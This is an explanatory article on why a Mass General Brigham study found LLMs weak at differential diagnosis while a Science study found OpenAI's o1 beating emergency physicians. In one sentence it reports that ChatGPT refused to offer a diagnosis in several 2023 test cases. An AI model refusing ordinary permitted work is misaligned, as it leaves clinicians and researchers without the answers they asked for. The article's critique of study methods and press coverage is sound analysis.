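# Why one 2026 study found AI chatbots failing at early diagnosis while others found AI beating doctors

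## How a diagnosis is reached and how AI is tested on it

Large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can read a description of a patient and suggest possible diagnoses. Researchers disagree about how far to trust those suggestions, and in April 2026 two teams, both working largely from Boston's teaching hospitals, published results that seem to conflict. On 13 April, Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026) reported in *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* that when 21 LLMs had to list the conditions that could explain a patient's early findings, their failure rates often exceeded 80%. On 30 April, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) reported in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* that an OpenAI model diagnosed real emergency patients more accurately than two attending physicians (senior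 doctors who have finished their training). The model's lead was widest at triage, when the least is known about a patient.

The two studies disagree about how well AI performs at the start of a case. The April 13 paper came from the hospital group Mass General Brigham (the MGB study). Its lead author, Arya Rao, said in Mass General Brigham's *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities* that the models "struggle at the open-ended start of a case". Brodeur and colleagues, whose paper appeared in the journal Science (the Science study), found their model furthest ahead of the doctors at that stage. OpenAI's o1, the model that beat the physicians in the Science study's emergency test, was also one of the 21 models in the MGB study.

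### From chest pain to a diagnosis

A hypothetical 58-year-old man arrives at an emergency department with chest pain. The triage nurse, who decides which patients need a doctor first, has his age, pulse, blood pressure and a sentence or two about the pain. That is enough to move him to the front of the queue and order an electrocardiogram (ECG), which records the heart's electrical activity, but far too little to diagnose him.

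A doctor then takes the history. The pain came on within seconds as he lifted a suitcase, was at its worst straight away, and has since moved through to his back. He has high blood pressure and stopped taking his tablets in the spring. He has had no cough or fever and has not been on a long flight. The doctor hears air moving normally in both lungs, but his blood pressure is much lower in his left arm than in his right. The ECG shows a slight abnormality that could have several causes.

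By now she has a differential diagnosis, a list of conditions that could explain the findings. For this man it might include heart attack, aortic dissection (a tear in the inner wall of the body's main artery), pulmonary embolism (a clot in the lungs), pericarditis (inflammation of the sac around the heart), acid reflux and a strained muscle. She began the list when she read the triage note and has been revising it since. The normal breath sounds made a collapsed lung less likely, and the mismatch between his arms moved dissection up the list. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft paper, describes diagnosis as a loop of this sort, in which each answer changes what the doctor asks or orders next.

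The doctor uses the list to choose tests. A suspected heart attack calls for a blood test for troponin, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle, and a suspected dissection calls for a CT scan of the aorta. Marc Succi, the MGB study's senior author, said in TechTarget's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning, study finds* that the differential "sets the stage for the entire subsequent medical visit". He gave the example of heart failure and asthma, which can cause much the same symptoms, so doctors order tests to tell them apart.

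She also uses it to keep track of dangerous possibilities. Heart attacks are far more common than dissections, and if this man's troponin comes back a little high, that fits a heart attack, but a dissection can raise troponin too. A doctor who had already settled on a heart attack might give him drugs that stop blood from clotting, which can be fatal in a man with a torn aorta. Doctors call a condition like dissection a cannot-miss diagnosis because it is dangerous enough to belong on the list even when it is unlikely. Settling on one answer before weighing the others is a mistake they call premature closure.

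Here dissection is on the list, so the doctor orders the scan before she starts any treatment, and the scan shows the tear. Aortic dissection is the final diagnosis, the single condition the doctor settles on once the results are in, and the man goes to surgery.

Anyone trained to read the scan could have named the dissection. The harder step was thinking to order the scan, and a test that scores only the final diagnosis will miss most of that skill. The earlier step is also much harder to score. The final diagnosis has one correct answer, a torn aorta, but two good doctors could write different lists of possible diagnoses for this man at triage, one with pericarditis and one without, and it would be odd to call either wrong.

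### The AI systems

An LLM is an AI system that is trained on a very large body of text and answers in free text. It will list possible conditions much as a doctor would if it is given the triage note above and asked what could be wrong. An off-the-shelf model is a general-purpose LLM used as sold, without added medical tools or workflow. Rao and colleagues tested only off-the-shelf models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, DeepSeek and xAI, with web search switched off. They describe the results as a baseline and accept that the same models might do better with clinical guidelines, calculators or other tools.

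A reasoning model is an LLM that its developer has trained to work through intermediate steps before it answers. For the man with chest pain, those steps might include working out what could cause both the back pain and the unequal arms. A reasoning model can still be off-the-shelf. Rao and colleagues classed 11 of their 21 models as reasoning models, including o1. The models are no longer new, and neither of the April papers covers one released in 2026. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), the preprint of the Science study, dates the preview version of o1 to September 2024 and o1 itself to that December.

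An orchestrated system is software that directs one or more LLMs through set roles and steps. In Microsoft's version, the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), a single LLM plays a panel of five doctors. As Nori and colleagues describe it, "Dr. Hypothesis" keeps a ranked list of the three most likely conditions and updates their probabilities after every finding, while "Dr. Test-Chooser" picks up to three tests that would best distinguish between them. "Dr. Challenger" argues against the leading diagnosis and proposes tests that could disprove it. A fourth role objects to expensive tests that would add little information, and a fifth checks the panel's orders for errors. After a structured debate, the panel asks a question, orders tests or commits to a diagnosis. With the chest-pain patient, Dr. Challenger would ideally suggest a problem with the aorta while the other roles focus on the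 troponin.

Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026), which covered the system's publication in Science that October, contrasts this with the usual approach, where a model receives the symptoms, lab results and scans all at once and produces a diagnosis. MAI-DxO can run on LLMs from several companies, so a high score reflects both the LLM and the software directing it. Separating their contributions requires testing the same LLM without the software.

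### The test material

A vignette is a written patient case prepared for teaching or testing. The MGB study used 29 vignettes from the MSD Manual, a medical reference whose website includes practice cases for professionals. Each case proceeds in stages: differential diagnosis, testing, final diagnosis and management. The questions are select-all-that-apply, and clinical experts wrote the answer key. The Science study used several other sets, including 20 cases from NEJM Healer, a training programme that uses virtual patients and also releases information in stages.

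Vignettes are good for locating a weakness because every model gets the same question at the same point, and the examiners can stop the case wherever they like. In the MGB study, a model that got the differential wrong still received the information for the next stage, so the early mistake did not lower its later scores. In a hospital, the same mistake might well mean that nobody orders the scan and the dissection is missed. But someone has tidied the case beforehand. A vignette of the chest-pain patient would give both arm pressures, so the model would not have to suggest measuring the second arm. Brodeur and colleagues warn that this tidying, along with the use of questions originally written for education, may make AI look better than it would on the messy data of ordinary care.

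A model may also have seen the published cases during training, and Rao and colleagues say they cannot rule this out for their study. There is some evidence for this concern, although it comes from an older model. *Quo Vadis, AI-Empowered Doctor?* reports that GPT-4 performed significantly worse on unpublished vignettes than on published internal medicine cases. One way to avoid the problem is to keep the cases secret. Brodeur and colleagues had six cases that had never been made public, but six is so few that even a 20-point lead over doctors fell just short of statistical significance.

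The New England Journal of Medicine (NEJM) has long published clinicopathological conferences (CPCs), in which an expert reasons through a difficult real case before learning the confirmed diagnosis. Researchers have tested diagnostic software on these cases since the 1950s, so results can be compared across generations of machines, and the cases are hard enough to leave room for improvement. Brodeur and colleagues used 143 of them. Because the journal chooses the cases to be instructive, they don't show how a model handles routine clinic visits. A system that did well on them might still order unnecessary scans for a patient with a pulled muscle.

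The usual test format also makes the task easier for the AI. As Nori and colleagues point out, earlier studies provided the whole case at the start and asked for a list of diagnoses, which assumes that somebody has already collected the right information. The cases are also published, so a model may have seen them in training. Brodeur and colleagues found that o1-preview's accuracy was 79.8% on cases from before its training data ended and 73.5% on later ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This is mildly reassuring, but the percentages imply only about 34 cases in the later group, so the comparison could have missed a modest effect of memorisation.

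For their emergency test, Brodeur and colleagues used the records of 76 randomly selected patients from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o and two attending physicians each offered up to five diagnoses per patient at triage, at the first assessment by an emergency physician, and at admission to a ward or intensive care. Two other attendings scored the lists without knowing which came from a machine. Asked to guess, one answered "can't tell" for 84% of the lists and the other for 94%.

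This is the closest of the materials to actual practice, since the text came straight from the record with its gaps and clutter left in. The records are private, so a model is unlikely to have seen them in training, but other researchers can't freely rerun the test. If the man with chest pain is grey and sweating, a reader of his file learns this only if someone typed it in, and the two physicians in the comparison had the same limitation. The lists did not affect anyone's treatment. Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI at the University of Surrey, objected on this ground in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* to a press release about AI beating doctors at "emergency room decisions". He said the task was to give a second opinion, and nobody was managing a patient in real time. Brodeur and colleagues call the experiment a proof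 of concept and note that emergency doctors often care less about the exact diagnosis than about how urgent a case is, where the patient should go and what to do immediately.

**Simulated encounters.** In these tests, the AI has to ask for the information it needs. Nori and colleagues at Microsoft turned 304 CPC cases into the Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark, which they gave to doctors as well as AI systems. The test-taker starts with two or three sentences about the patient, such as a 29-year-old woman with a sore throat and with swelling and bleeding near the tonsils who has not improved after antimicrobial drugs. A separate LLM, the Gatekeeper, holds the full case file and releases a finding only in reply to a specific request. The benchmark also adds up the cost of every test, which discourages ordering all of them. Of the four materials, this is the only one that tests whether the test-taker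 thinks to ask for a finding like the left-arm measurement in the chest-pain example.

The simulation isn't fully realistic. When someone orders a test that the original patient never had, the Gatekeeper makes up a plausible result. Physicians reviewed 508 of its replies, flagged eight as possibly problematic and agreed that none gave away the diagnosis. That is fairly good evidence against leaks, but it doesn't show that the invented results match what the real patient's would have been. The Gatekeeper also replies in clear clinical language, whereas real patients forget things and contradict themselves. The test still uses CPC cases, so it has the same bias towards difficult ones.

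### What could explain the conflict

The two April studies differ in enough ways that both could be accurate. There are five main candidates for what separates them:

- Scoring. Rao and colleagues gave credit only for a fully correct answer, while Brodeur and colleagues, in the emergency test, looked for the true diagnosis or something very close to it somewhere on the list.
- The information available. LLMs may do badly when they have little to go on, or the "early" stage of a vignette and the triage note of a real patient may simply contain different things.
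- The models and their set-up. Rao and colleagues ran many models at default settings and left optional reasoning modes off. Other teams chose one strong model, or built an orchestrated system around it.
- The doctors used for comparison. The emergency test had two attending physicians, Microsoft's benchmark had generalists, and the MGB study had no doctors at all.
- The distance between tests and real use. A score on a written case, high or low, may be a poor guide to what happens when a doctor consults the same model on a busy shift, or when a frightened man types his symptoms into it at home.

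## The view that chatbots cannot yet handle early diagnosis

The MGB study is the main evidence for this view. It argues that off-the-shelf LLMs are good at naming a disease once the test results are in, but poor at working out what the disease could be before then. It also argues that the usual ways of testing AI hide this weakness, and that companies are marketing chatbots to patients based on those tests.

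### How the study worked

Between January and December 2025, Rao and colleagues tested 21 models on 29 cases from the MSD Manual. The models ranged from GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash to GPT-5, Grok 4, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3.0 Pro. Each model worked through every case three times, because an LLM can answer the same question differently each time. This produced 16,254 responses, or 258 per run and about nine per case.

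The questions fell into five types. Four matched the four stages of a case, from differential diagnosis to management, and the fifth, "miscellaneous," covered medical knowledge relevant to the case.

Each model answered the questions in sequence, with its earlier answers kept in context. For most models, the researchers wrote a program that sent the whole conversation again with each new question. For o1 and two other OpenAI models, they entered the case piece by piece in a single web chat. When asked for the final diagnosis, a model therefore had both the test results and its own earlier differential. The researchers left optional reasoning settings off.

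Nine medical students graded the models' free-text answers by matching them to the options in the MSD Manual's answer key. One student graded each response, and usually a different student graded each of the three runs. An answer got full credit only if it included every correct option and no incorrect ones. If the man with chest pain were an MSD case and pericarditis were on the key, a model that listed heart attack, dissection and pulmonary embolism but left out pericarditis would not get full credit.

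The study reports results on two easily confused scales. Partial-credit accuracy measures how much of an answer was right. The failure rate is the share of questions a model did not get fully right, so a nearly complete answer counts the same as a useless one.

### What the models got right and wrong

On partial-credit accuracy, the models look good and rather alike. All 21 scored between 0.81 and 0.90 overall. The differences between question types were larger than that. Rao and colleagues estimated them with a regression that allowed for some questions being harder than others, using diagnostic testing as the point of comparison:

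| Question type | Accuracy relative to diagnostic testing | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Final diagnosis | +0.13 | 0.12 to 0.15 |
| Miscellaneous | +0.08 | 0.07 to 0.09 |
| Management | +0.05 | 0.04 to 0.07 |
| Differential diagnosis | −0.08 | −0.09 to −0.06 |

The gap between differential and final diagnosis is therefore about 21 percentage points. According to a commentary on the medical website Peter Attia MD, the models' accuracy is around 75% for differentials and 85–95% for final diagnosis and management.

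Rao and colleagues write that failure rates often exceeded 0.80 for differentials, meaning that models failed to produce a fully correct differential more than four times in five. HealthDay (2026), a medical news service, reported that all 21 models exceeded that rate. Failure rates for final diagnosis were below 0.40.

Reasoning models averaged 0.76 on PrIME-LLM, the study's composite score, compared with 0.67 for the other models. That 9-point gap is large, given that the best and worst models were only 14 points apart. The reported p-value (about two in a trillion) overstates the certainty, because the researchers counted three runs of the same model as three separate data points. Reasoning models also tend to be newer, so some of their lead may come from other improvements. GPT-4.5, which the researchers did not class as a reasoning model, finished in the top group with GPT-5 and Grok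 4. In the regression, reasoning models were about 4 points more accurate, which is a fifth of the gap in accuracy between differential and final diagnosis.

The patient's age and sex did not significantly predict accuracy in the regression, although failure rates were highest in cases about young and middle-aged adults. Difficulty with images did not explain the weakness either. Of the 18 models that could read scans and ECGs, seven were significantly more accurate on questions with images than on text-only questions, and the other 11 showed no clear difference.

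The paper is inconsistent about which model scored lowest. The abstract names Gemini 1.5 Flash, which scored 0.64 on PrIME-LLM, but a passage in the results gives Claude 3.5 Haiku the lowest score. Both are older, cheaper models, and the paper's argument does not depend on which was worse.

### The PrIME-LLM score

Rao and colleagues designed PrIME-LLM (the Proportional Index of Medical Evaluation for LLMs) to reward models that do well at every stage. Succi explained in Medical Economics' *Can AI think like a physician?* (2026) that a simple average can make a model look better than it is, even when it is very weak in one important area.

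The PrIME-LLM score comes from a radar plot, a chart whose axes spread out from a central point. The plot has five axes, one for each question type. Marking the model's accuracy on each axis and joining the marks makes a five-sided shape. The score is the area of that shape divided by the area for a perfect model.

This definition leads to a simple formula. With the axes evenly spaced, neighbouring ones are 72 degrees apart, and the shape consists of five triangles that meet at the centre. If the accuracies on two neighbouring axes are a and b, the triangle between them has an area of ½ × a × b × sin 72°. For a perfect model, a and b are both 1 and each triangle has an area of ½ × sin 72°. The ½ × sin 72° cancels when you divide one total by the other, which leaves a fifth of the sum of the products of neighbouring accuracies:

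PrIME-LLM = (DD × DT + DT × FD + FD × M + M × Q + Q × DD) ÷ 5

Here DD is accuracy on differential diagnosis, DT on diagnostic testing, FD on final diagnosis, M on management and Q on miscellaneous questions.

Suppose a model scores 0.75, 0.83, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.93 on these, which is close to the pattern in the study. The five products add up to 3.80, and dividing by five gives a PrIME-LLM score of 0.76. For a model like this, the score is almost exactly the square of its average accuracy, which is 0.87 here.

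Squaring numbers in this range spreads them out. The lowest and highest overall accuracies in the study, 0.81 and 0.90, have squares of about 0.66 and 0.81, so a 9-point gap becomes a 15-point gap. The reported PrIME-LLM scores run from 0.64 to 0.78, a 14-point gap. The match is only rough, since overall accuracy averages over questions and PrIME-LLM weights each question type equally, but squaring seems to account for most of the wider spread. Squaring also increases the random variation between runs, so the wider spread doesn't make it easier to tell two models apart.

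Rao and colleagues say that plain accuracy "obscures important differences in multidimensional reasoning" that their score, PrIME-LLM, reveals. Yet they also report a rank correlation of 0.98 between the two measures, where 1 would mean identical rankings. If plain accuracy had overrated models with uneven performance, some of those models should have ranked lower on PrIME-LLM, but hardly any did.

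The PrIME-LLM score penalizes uneven performance very little. The Attia commentary gives the example of a model that scores only 50% in one domain but still averages 85%. If its other four scores are equal, its PrIME-LLM score is 0.715, compared with 0.723 for a perfectly balanced model with the same average. The order of the axes can matter more. A model with two scores of 0.5 and three perfect ones gets 0.65 if the two weak domains are adjacent on the plot and 0.60 if they aren't.

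None of this undermines the finding about differentials, which comes from the separate scores for each question type. Those five scores are also more useful for finding a model's weaknesses, because PrIME-LLM obscures a weak domain almost as much as an average does.

### Why the authors think the models fail

Rao and colleagues think the gap between LLMs' scores on differential and final diagnosis reflects a basic difference between LLMs and doctors. Doctors keep several possibilities open and narrow them down as evidence arrives, whereas LLMs "collapse prematurely onto single answers". On this account, the models' high scores on final diagnosis are not reassuring, because a model that jumps to the most likely diagnosis will usually be right when all the evidence points to one disease. Rao and colleagues call the models' reasoning "brittle precisely where uncertainty and nuance matter most".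 They worry that benchmarks which reward only the final answer will encourage developers to build more models that take the same shortcut.

Succi told TechTarget that diagnosis from a complete and well-organised file is "like an open book test". Doctors rarely start with such a file. Hall (2026), in *Large Language Models and Clinical Reasoning*, quotes him as saying that a wrong differential followed by the right answer "also isn't okay", because the patient may have had 20 unnecessary tests first. In the Medical Economics interview, he gave the example of a stroke patient whose care is delayed by an hour because the model was working through conditions that should never have been on the list.

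These are reasonable worries, but the study didn't measure delays or unnecessary tests. The model received the next set of findings whatever it had asked for, although Succi told TechTarget that the LLM "has to order its own lab test" and then get information based on it. The study therefore can't show how much harm a mistake at the first stage would do.

The evidence for premature closure is also less direct than the study's wording suggests. A model can fail a differential question by leaving out a condition or by adding one that isn't in the answer key. Only the first looks like premature closure, but the published failure rates combine the two. A partial-credit accuracy of around 75% also suggests that the models usually got much of the list right, which is hard to reconcile with settling on a single answer. The study included no doctors, so it can't show that they would have kept more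 possibilities open on the same questions.

Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026), in *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models*, review ways of scoring how an AI reasons about patients and agree with the MGB study that LLMs are prone to premature closure. They also describe work by McCoy and colleagues using script concordance tests, in which the test-taker starts with a possible diagnosis, learns one new fact and rates how much more or less likely the diagnosis has become, from −2 to +2. The score depends on agreement with a panel of experts. Across 750 such items, ten leading LLMs chose the extreme ratings too often and the neutral one too rarely. The reasoning models were overconfident too, and Jiang and colleagues suggest that training a model to reason in steps may even encourage it to commit early. This test comes much closer to measuring premature closure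 than a failure rate does, because it tests how far a small piece of evidence changes a model's opinion.

Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues ran a larger test with newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. In *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026), they gave 32 LLMs 20 difficult blood-cancer cases in three rounds and let the models request information one item at a time. Every model did worst on differential reasoning. The average score was 43.6% on differential reasoning and 66.6% on the diagnosis itself. That 23-point gap is similar to the one in the MGB study, although the cases and scoring were very different. When a model's first-round diagnosis was wrong or only partly right, the model failed to reach the correct one by the third round about two-thirds of the time.

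This is good independent support for the claim that differentials are a weak point, but weaker support for the idea that premature closure is the main reason. Braitsch and colleagues list premature closure among the most common errors in the models' written reasoning, but they found errors of any kind in only 89 of the 1,008 samples they examined. Models also varied a lot. Claude Opus 4.5 corrected all six of its initial mistakes, while one of the Qwen models corrected one of 14. The cases were also rare and complicated cancers, and an LLM judged the answers after the researchers had checked its marking against one blood specialist's.

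### Has the weakness persisted?

Succi's group had run a similar study three years earlier. In January 2023 they gave ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, all 36 cases in the MSD Manual at the time, leaving out questions that needed images. Rao, Pang and colleagues (2023) reported in *Assessing the Utility of ChatGPT Throughout the Entire Clinical Workflow* that it got 71.7% of the available points. It did best on final diagnosis, at 76.9%, and worst on differentials, at 60.3%. It scored highest on the case of a young man with testicular cancer and lowest on that of a 31-year-old woman whose recurrent headaches came from a pheochromocytoma, a rare adrenal tumour. In several cases it refused to offer a diagnosis.

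The 2023 study gave a point for each correct decision, so the fair comparison is with the partial-credit figures from 2026. Accuracy on differential diagnosis rose from about 60% to about 75%. Accuracy on final diagnosis rose by a similar amount or slightly more, so the gap between them is now around 21 points, compared with 17 in 2023. The comparison is approximate because the studies used different numbers of cases and the later one included images.

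Rao and colleagues say that the limitation "persists across model generations", and they are right about the gap, since differentials were the weakest of the patient-focused stages in 2023 and still are. Succi's stronger claim in the Medical Economics interview, that there "really has not been a lot of performance improvement in differential diagnosis", seems too pessimistic. A rise of 15 points means that the models make over a third fewer errors than ChatGPT did in 2023.

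Succi doubts that the problem will go away. In Healthcare Innovation's *Implications of AI Chatbots Performing Poorly at Differential Diagnosis*, he said he had expected the models to be better by now, and he blamed an inherent limit of their architecture. He argued that LLMs predict patterns and need as much information as possible to do it well. Girish Nadkarni, chief AI officer of the Mount Sinai hospital group in New York, who was not involved in the study, made a similar argument in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is a chatbot your doctor?* (2026). He said chatbots mostly match patterns and so struggle when information is scarce, while humans can reason their way through.

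If the limit were built into the architecture, differential scores should level off at some point, but neither study shows this. In the MGB study, newer releases generally beat older ones from the same company, and Braitsch and colleagues found a moderate correlation between how recent a model was and how well it did overall. A persistent gap between two rising scores could mean only that differentials are harder, for LLMs and perhaps for people.

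### Limits of the study and outside reaction

Besides the lack of outside tools, Rao and colleagues list as a limitation that they reached some models through a programming interface and others through a website, so the conditions were slightly uneven. They also say the study was not designed to compare LLMs with doctors.

Succi defended the choice of off-the-shelf models to Medical Economics, saying that patients and most primary care doctors are far more likely to use ChatGPT or Claude than a specialised medical system. That is a good reason to study them, but the results don't transfer to the purpose-built systems that some hospitals may buy.

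The study notes that the models may have seen these public cases in training. This can't explain the poor differential diagnoses, because it would presumably have raised the scores. If anything, the models' true performance could be worse.

Susana Manso García, a family doctor who works on AI for the Spanish Society of Family and Community Medicine, assessed the paper in Science Media Centre Spain's *AI models are still not reliable for unsupervised medical diagnosis*. She praised its method and thought it usefully tempered enthusiasm based on exam scores, but pointed out that written cases leave out the interaction between doctor and patient. She also thought that using medical students as graders made the results somewhat subjective, and noted that PrIME-LLM has not been widely validated.

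Her point about the graders is fair, but it probably matters less than it sounds because the students were matching answers to a fixed key. The three runs of each model usually had different graders and still produced very similar scores, so individual quirks can't have made much difference. But this comparison would not reveal a habit the graders shared, such as rejecting an answer that used a broader term than the key. The 2023 study had two people score every answer and compare results, a check that the 2026 study dropped.

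The study recommends that doctors supervise any clinical use of LLMs and limit them to tasks with little uncertainty. Succi is comfortable with AI for visit notes, summaries and billing, where a mistake may cost money but doesn't hurt a patient. The evidence supports this caution, since even a model that gets 75% of a differential right could still miss the dissection.

### How the 80% figure spread

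Most people who heard about the study heard one number, which the press release described differently from the paper. The paper's wording was "not answered fully correctly". Mass General Brigham's press release said every model failed more than 80% of the time to produce an "appropriate" differential. Many doctors would call a list with one omission appropriate, even though it is not fully correct. Succi was more exact when he told Healthcare Innovation that the models failed in "getting the full list".

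The press release also stated that all the models reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time, but some models had failure rates of nearly 40%. *AI fails at primary patient diagnosis more than 80% of the time*, a Euronews article by Iraola Iribarren (2026), gave a range of about 60% to over 90% for final diagnosis, which fits those failure rates. The 90% figure looks like partial-credit accuracy, and if so the press release was comparing a lenient score for final diagnosis with a strict one for differentials. Medical Economics likened the gap between the two numbers to that between a search engine and a clinician. The gap is smaller when both tasks are scored the same way. With partial credit, the models scored roughly 75% on differentials and 85–95% on final diagnosis. Without it, they scored under 20% and more than 60%.

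Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* repeated both figures and added that ChatGPT had been about 72% accurate in 2023. A reader could easily conclude that chatbots had become much worse in three years.

Other outlets, including Euronews in its headline, dropped the word "differential" and so reported an incomplete list of possible diagnoses as a wrong diagnosis. Rai (2026) wrote in India's Business Standard that chatbots "misdiagnosed medical conditions in over 80 per cent of early clinical cases". The Philadelphia Inquirer ran a Washington Post report that the models "got it wrong 80% of the time".

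The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that collects news of harm caused by AI. Its AI-generated entry on the study, *AI Chatbots Frequently Misdiagnose Medical Cases, Study Finds* (2026), departs furthest from the original. It reports "incorrect medical diagnoses in over 80% of cases" when information was incomplete, and adds that error rates remained high even with full data. It classes the study as an "AI Incident" on the grounds that patients had already been harmed, although the 29 cases were teaching exercises and no patient received care based on the models' answers.

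## The view that AI already diagnoses better than doctors

Rao and colleagues tested 21 models and no doctors. In the Science study, Brodeur and colleagues compared one family of models, OpenAI's o1 series, with several hundred doctors. They ran six experiments, five on written cases and one on the records of real emergency patients. They argue that a general-purpose reasoning model now matches or beats doctors on most written tests of clinical reasoning, and that its ability carries over to ordinary hospital records.

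Most of those doctors took no part in the study. Only the emergency experiment had the same graders score doctors and a model on the same material. In the other five, the doctors' scores came from earlier papers that had used the same cases. The physician allenlimd points out in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks* that such comparisons can also reflect differences between sets of graders. The emergency experiment used o1, and the rest used the earlier o1-preview.

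### The emergency patients

Thomas Buckley, one of the two lead authors, called this the "most important" of the six experiments, according to Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Outperformed Doctors at Diagnosing Real-World E.R. Patients*. The researchers picked the 76 patients at random from people who had come to Beth Israel Deaconess within the same two weeks and gone on to a general medical ward or intensive care. Random selection prevented them from favouring patients who made good puzzles, as a journal's editors do. But the sample left out everyone the hospital sent home, so the experiment can't show whether o1 would wrongly suspect serious conditions, such as a torn aorta, in patients with minor ones, such as a pulled muscle.

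For each patient, the researchers took the text of the record at three moments. At triage, it included the patient's age, sex, vital signs and main complaint, and the nurse's note. After the emergency physician's assessment, it also included a full history, an examination, lab results and imaging reports. At admission, the ward or intensive care team had added notes. "We didn't pre-process the data at all," said Adam Rodman, a senior author, in *“Thinking” AI Outperforms Human Doctors on Real-Life Data*.

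From the second moment on, the record also contained the treating doctors' reasoning. An emergency physician's note has a passage on medical decision-making, and an admission note has an assessment of what is probably wrong. Both the doctors and the AI reading the file at admission could use these. Triage is therefore the comparison least affected by this problem, although even there the nurse had entered a presumptive diagnosis.

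The two attending physicians compared with o1, both specialists in internal medicine, read the same text and wrote their own lists of diagnoses. To hide who wrote each list, the researchers used software to reduce each answer to the names of the conditions. A separate LLM spelled out the abbreviations, so that "PE" became "pulmonary embolism". An emergency physician compared 100 of the converted lists with the originals and found one whose meaning had changed.

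Two other attendings established each patient's true diagnosis from the complete record, including follow-up visits, and then graded the lists. One of them was Rodman, a senior author of the study. His involvement would be a serious weakness if he could recognise the model's answers, but he and his colleague could seldom even guess who had written a list, so it probably did little harm.

The table gives the share of patients for whom a list included the exact diagnosis or something very close to it, with the number of patients in brackets.

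| Moment in care | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% (51) | 55.3% (42) | 50.0% (38) |
| Emergency physician's assessment | 72.4% (55) | 61.8% (47) | 52.6% (40) |
| Admission | 81.6% (62) | 78.9% (60) | 69.7% (53) |

*Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (epocrates, 2026) quotes the authors as writing that the gap was greatest "where there is the least information available", and most of the coverage repeated the point. The published figures support it only weakly. o1 led Physician 1 by nine patients at triage and eight at the next stage, and led Physician 2 by 13 and then 15. A safer conclusion is that o1 led both doctors through the first two stages and that the better of them had nearly caught up by admission.

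The two-patient gap between o1 and Physician 1 at admission was not statistically significant, and the nine-patient gap at triage may not be either. Because o1 and the doctors assessed the same patients, the usual test counts only the patients for whom one was right and the other wrong. A lead of nine is significant if there were fewer than about 20 such patients, for example if o1 alone was right 13 times and the doctor alone was right four times. If there were more, the lead could be due to chance. o1's lead over Physician 2 at triage passes the test much more easily.

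The grading was also fairly noisy. Before discussing their differences, the graders gave a list the same score 54% of the time. Their kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.51, which statisticians usually call moderate. The graders didn't know whose list they were reading, so the noise should blur a real gap between doctors and model and is unlikely to have created one. But a difference of two or three patients is weak evidence of a real gap.

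Even with these doubts, the result fits poorly with Succi and Nadkarni's explanation of the MGB study. If LLMs depended on plentiful information more than doctors do, o1 should have trailed at triage and caught up later. But the doctors depended on it more, since their scores rose by 24 and 20 points between triage and admission, while o1's rose by 14. According to the preprint, GPT-4o also did better than the doctors, and it isn't a reasoning model, so the lead didn't come only from o1's step-by-step reasoning.

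Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes one of the patients, who came in with a pulmonary embolism, improved on treatment and then got worse. The medical team suspected that the drug wasn't working. The AI model picked out a history of lupus, an autoimmune disease that can inflame the heart, and correctly suggested that this was the cause. A busy team could easily overlook that detail in a long record, so a second opinion might help even when everyone agrees on the first diagnosis.

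The experiment can't show who would be harmed by relying on o1. At triage the model missed the diagnosis in 25 of the 76 patients. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield, quoted by the Science Media Centre, complained that the paper doesn't analyse these failures, which might be concentrated among patients who are elderly, don't speak English or have unusual symptoms. The complaint is fair, but 25 failures are too few to establish whether such a pattern exists. A useful answer would need several hundred patients from more than one hospital.

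Rodman told Michigan Public that the model would probably have done less well with the records of someone who had spent a month in hospital. A stay that long produces hundreds of notes, whereas an emergency visit produces a short file. Many of those notes are copied forward from the day before, and the relevant detail may appear in only one.

### The journal cases

The largest set of written cases was all 143 diagnostic clinicopathological conference (CPC) cases that the New England Journal of Medicine published between 2021 and September 2024. The authors asked o1-preview for a ranked list of possible diagnoses in each case. The true diagnosis was on the list in 78.3% of cases (95% confidence interval 71% to 85%) and ranked first in 52%. The list included the true diagnosis or a near miss in 97.9% of cases.

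Where the correct diagnosis ranks on a list can matter a lot to a patient. One of the cases was an infection with *Erysipelothrix rhusiopathiae*, a bacterium that people usually catch from animals or fish. o1-preview ranked anthrax as the most likely cause and the correct infection third, so a doctor who read only the first line would have started treating anthrax. The answer still got full marks because the graders' scale, the Bond score, gives no extra credit for ranking the correct diagnosis higher. It was clearly better than GPT-4's answer, which did not list the infection at all.

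Brodeur and colleagues compared o1-preview with GPT-4 on 70 of these cases, which GPT-4 had answered for an earlier paper. The list from o1-preview included the exact diagnosis or something very close to it in 88.6% of them, compared with 72.9% for GPT-4. They also compared o1-preview with doctors on 101 cases for which doctors' answers were available, and it did better than the doctors with both its first choice and its top ten.

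Arjun Manrai, another senior author, said in Harvard Magazine's *AI Outperforms Doctors in Emergency Room Tasks, New Harvard Study Shows* that the cases are "full of either arcane or distracting matter". Solving them is easier for a reader who has read about thousands of rare diseases, and no doctor can match an LLM there. So a win on these cases is real but unsurprising. The cases may also be of little use for measuring further progress, because when one model comes close to the answer in 98% of them, the next can't do much better.

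The authors then asked o1-preview which tests it would order next. In 136 of the cases, two physicians compared its plans with what the patients' own doctors had done. They judged 87.5% of the plans exactly right, 11% helpful and 1.5% unhelpful. This is a better test of what the man with chest pain needed, which was for someone to think of ordering the scan.

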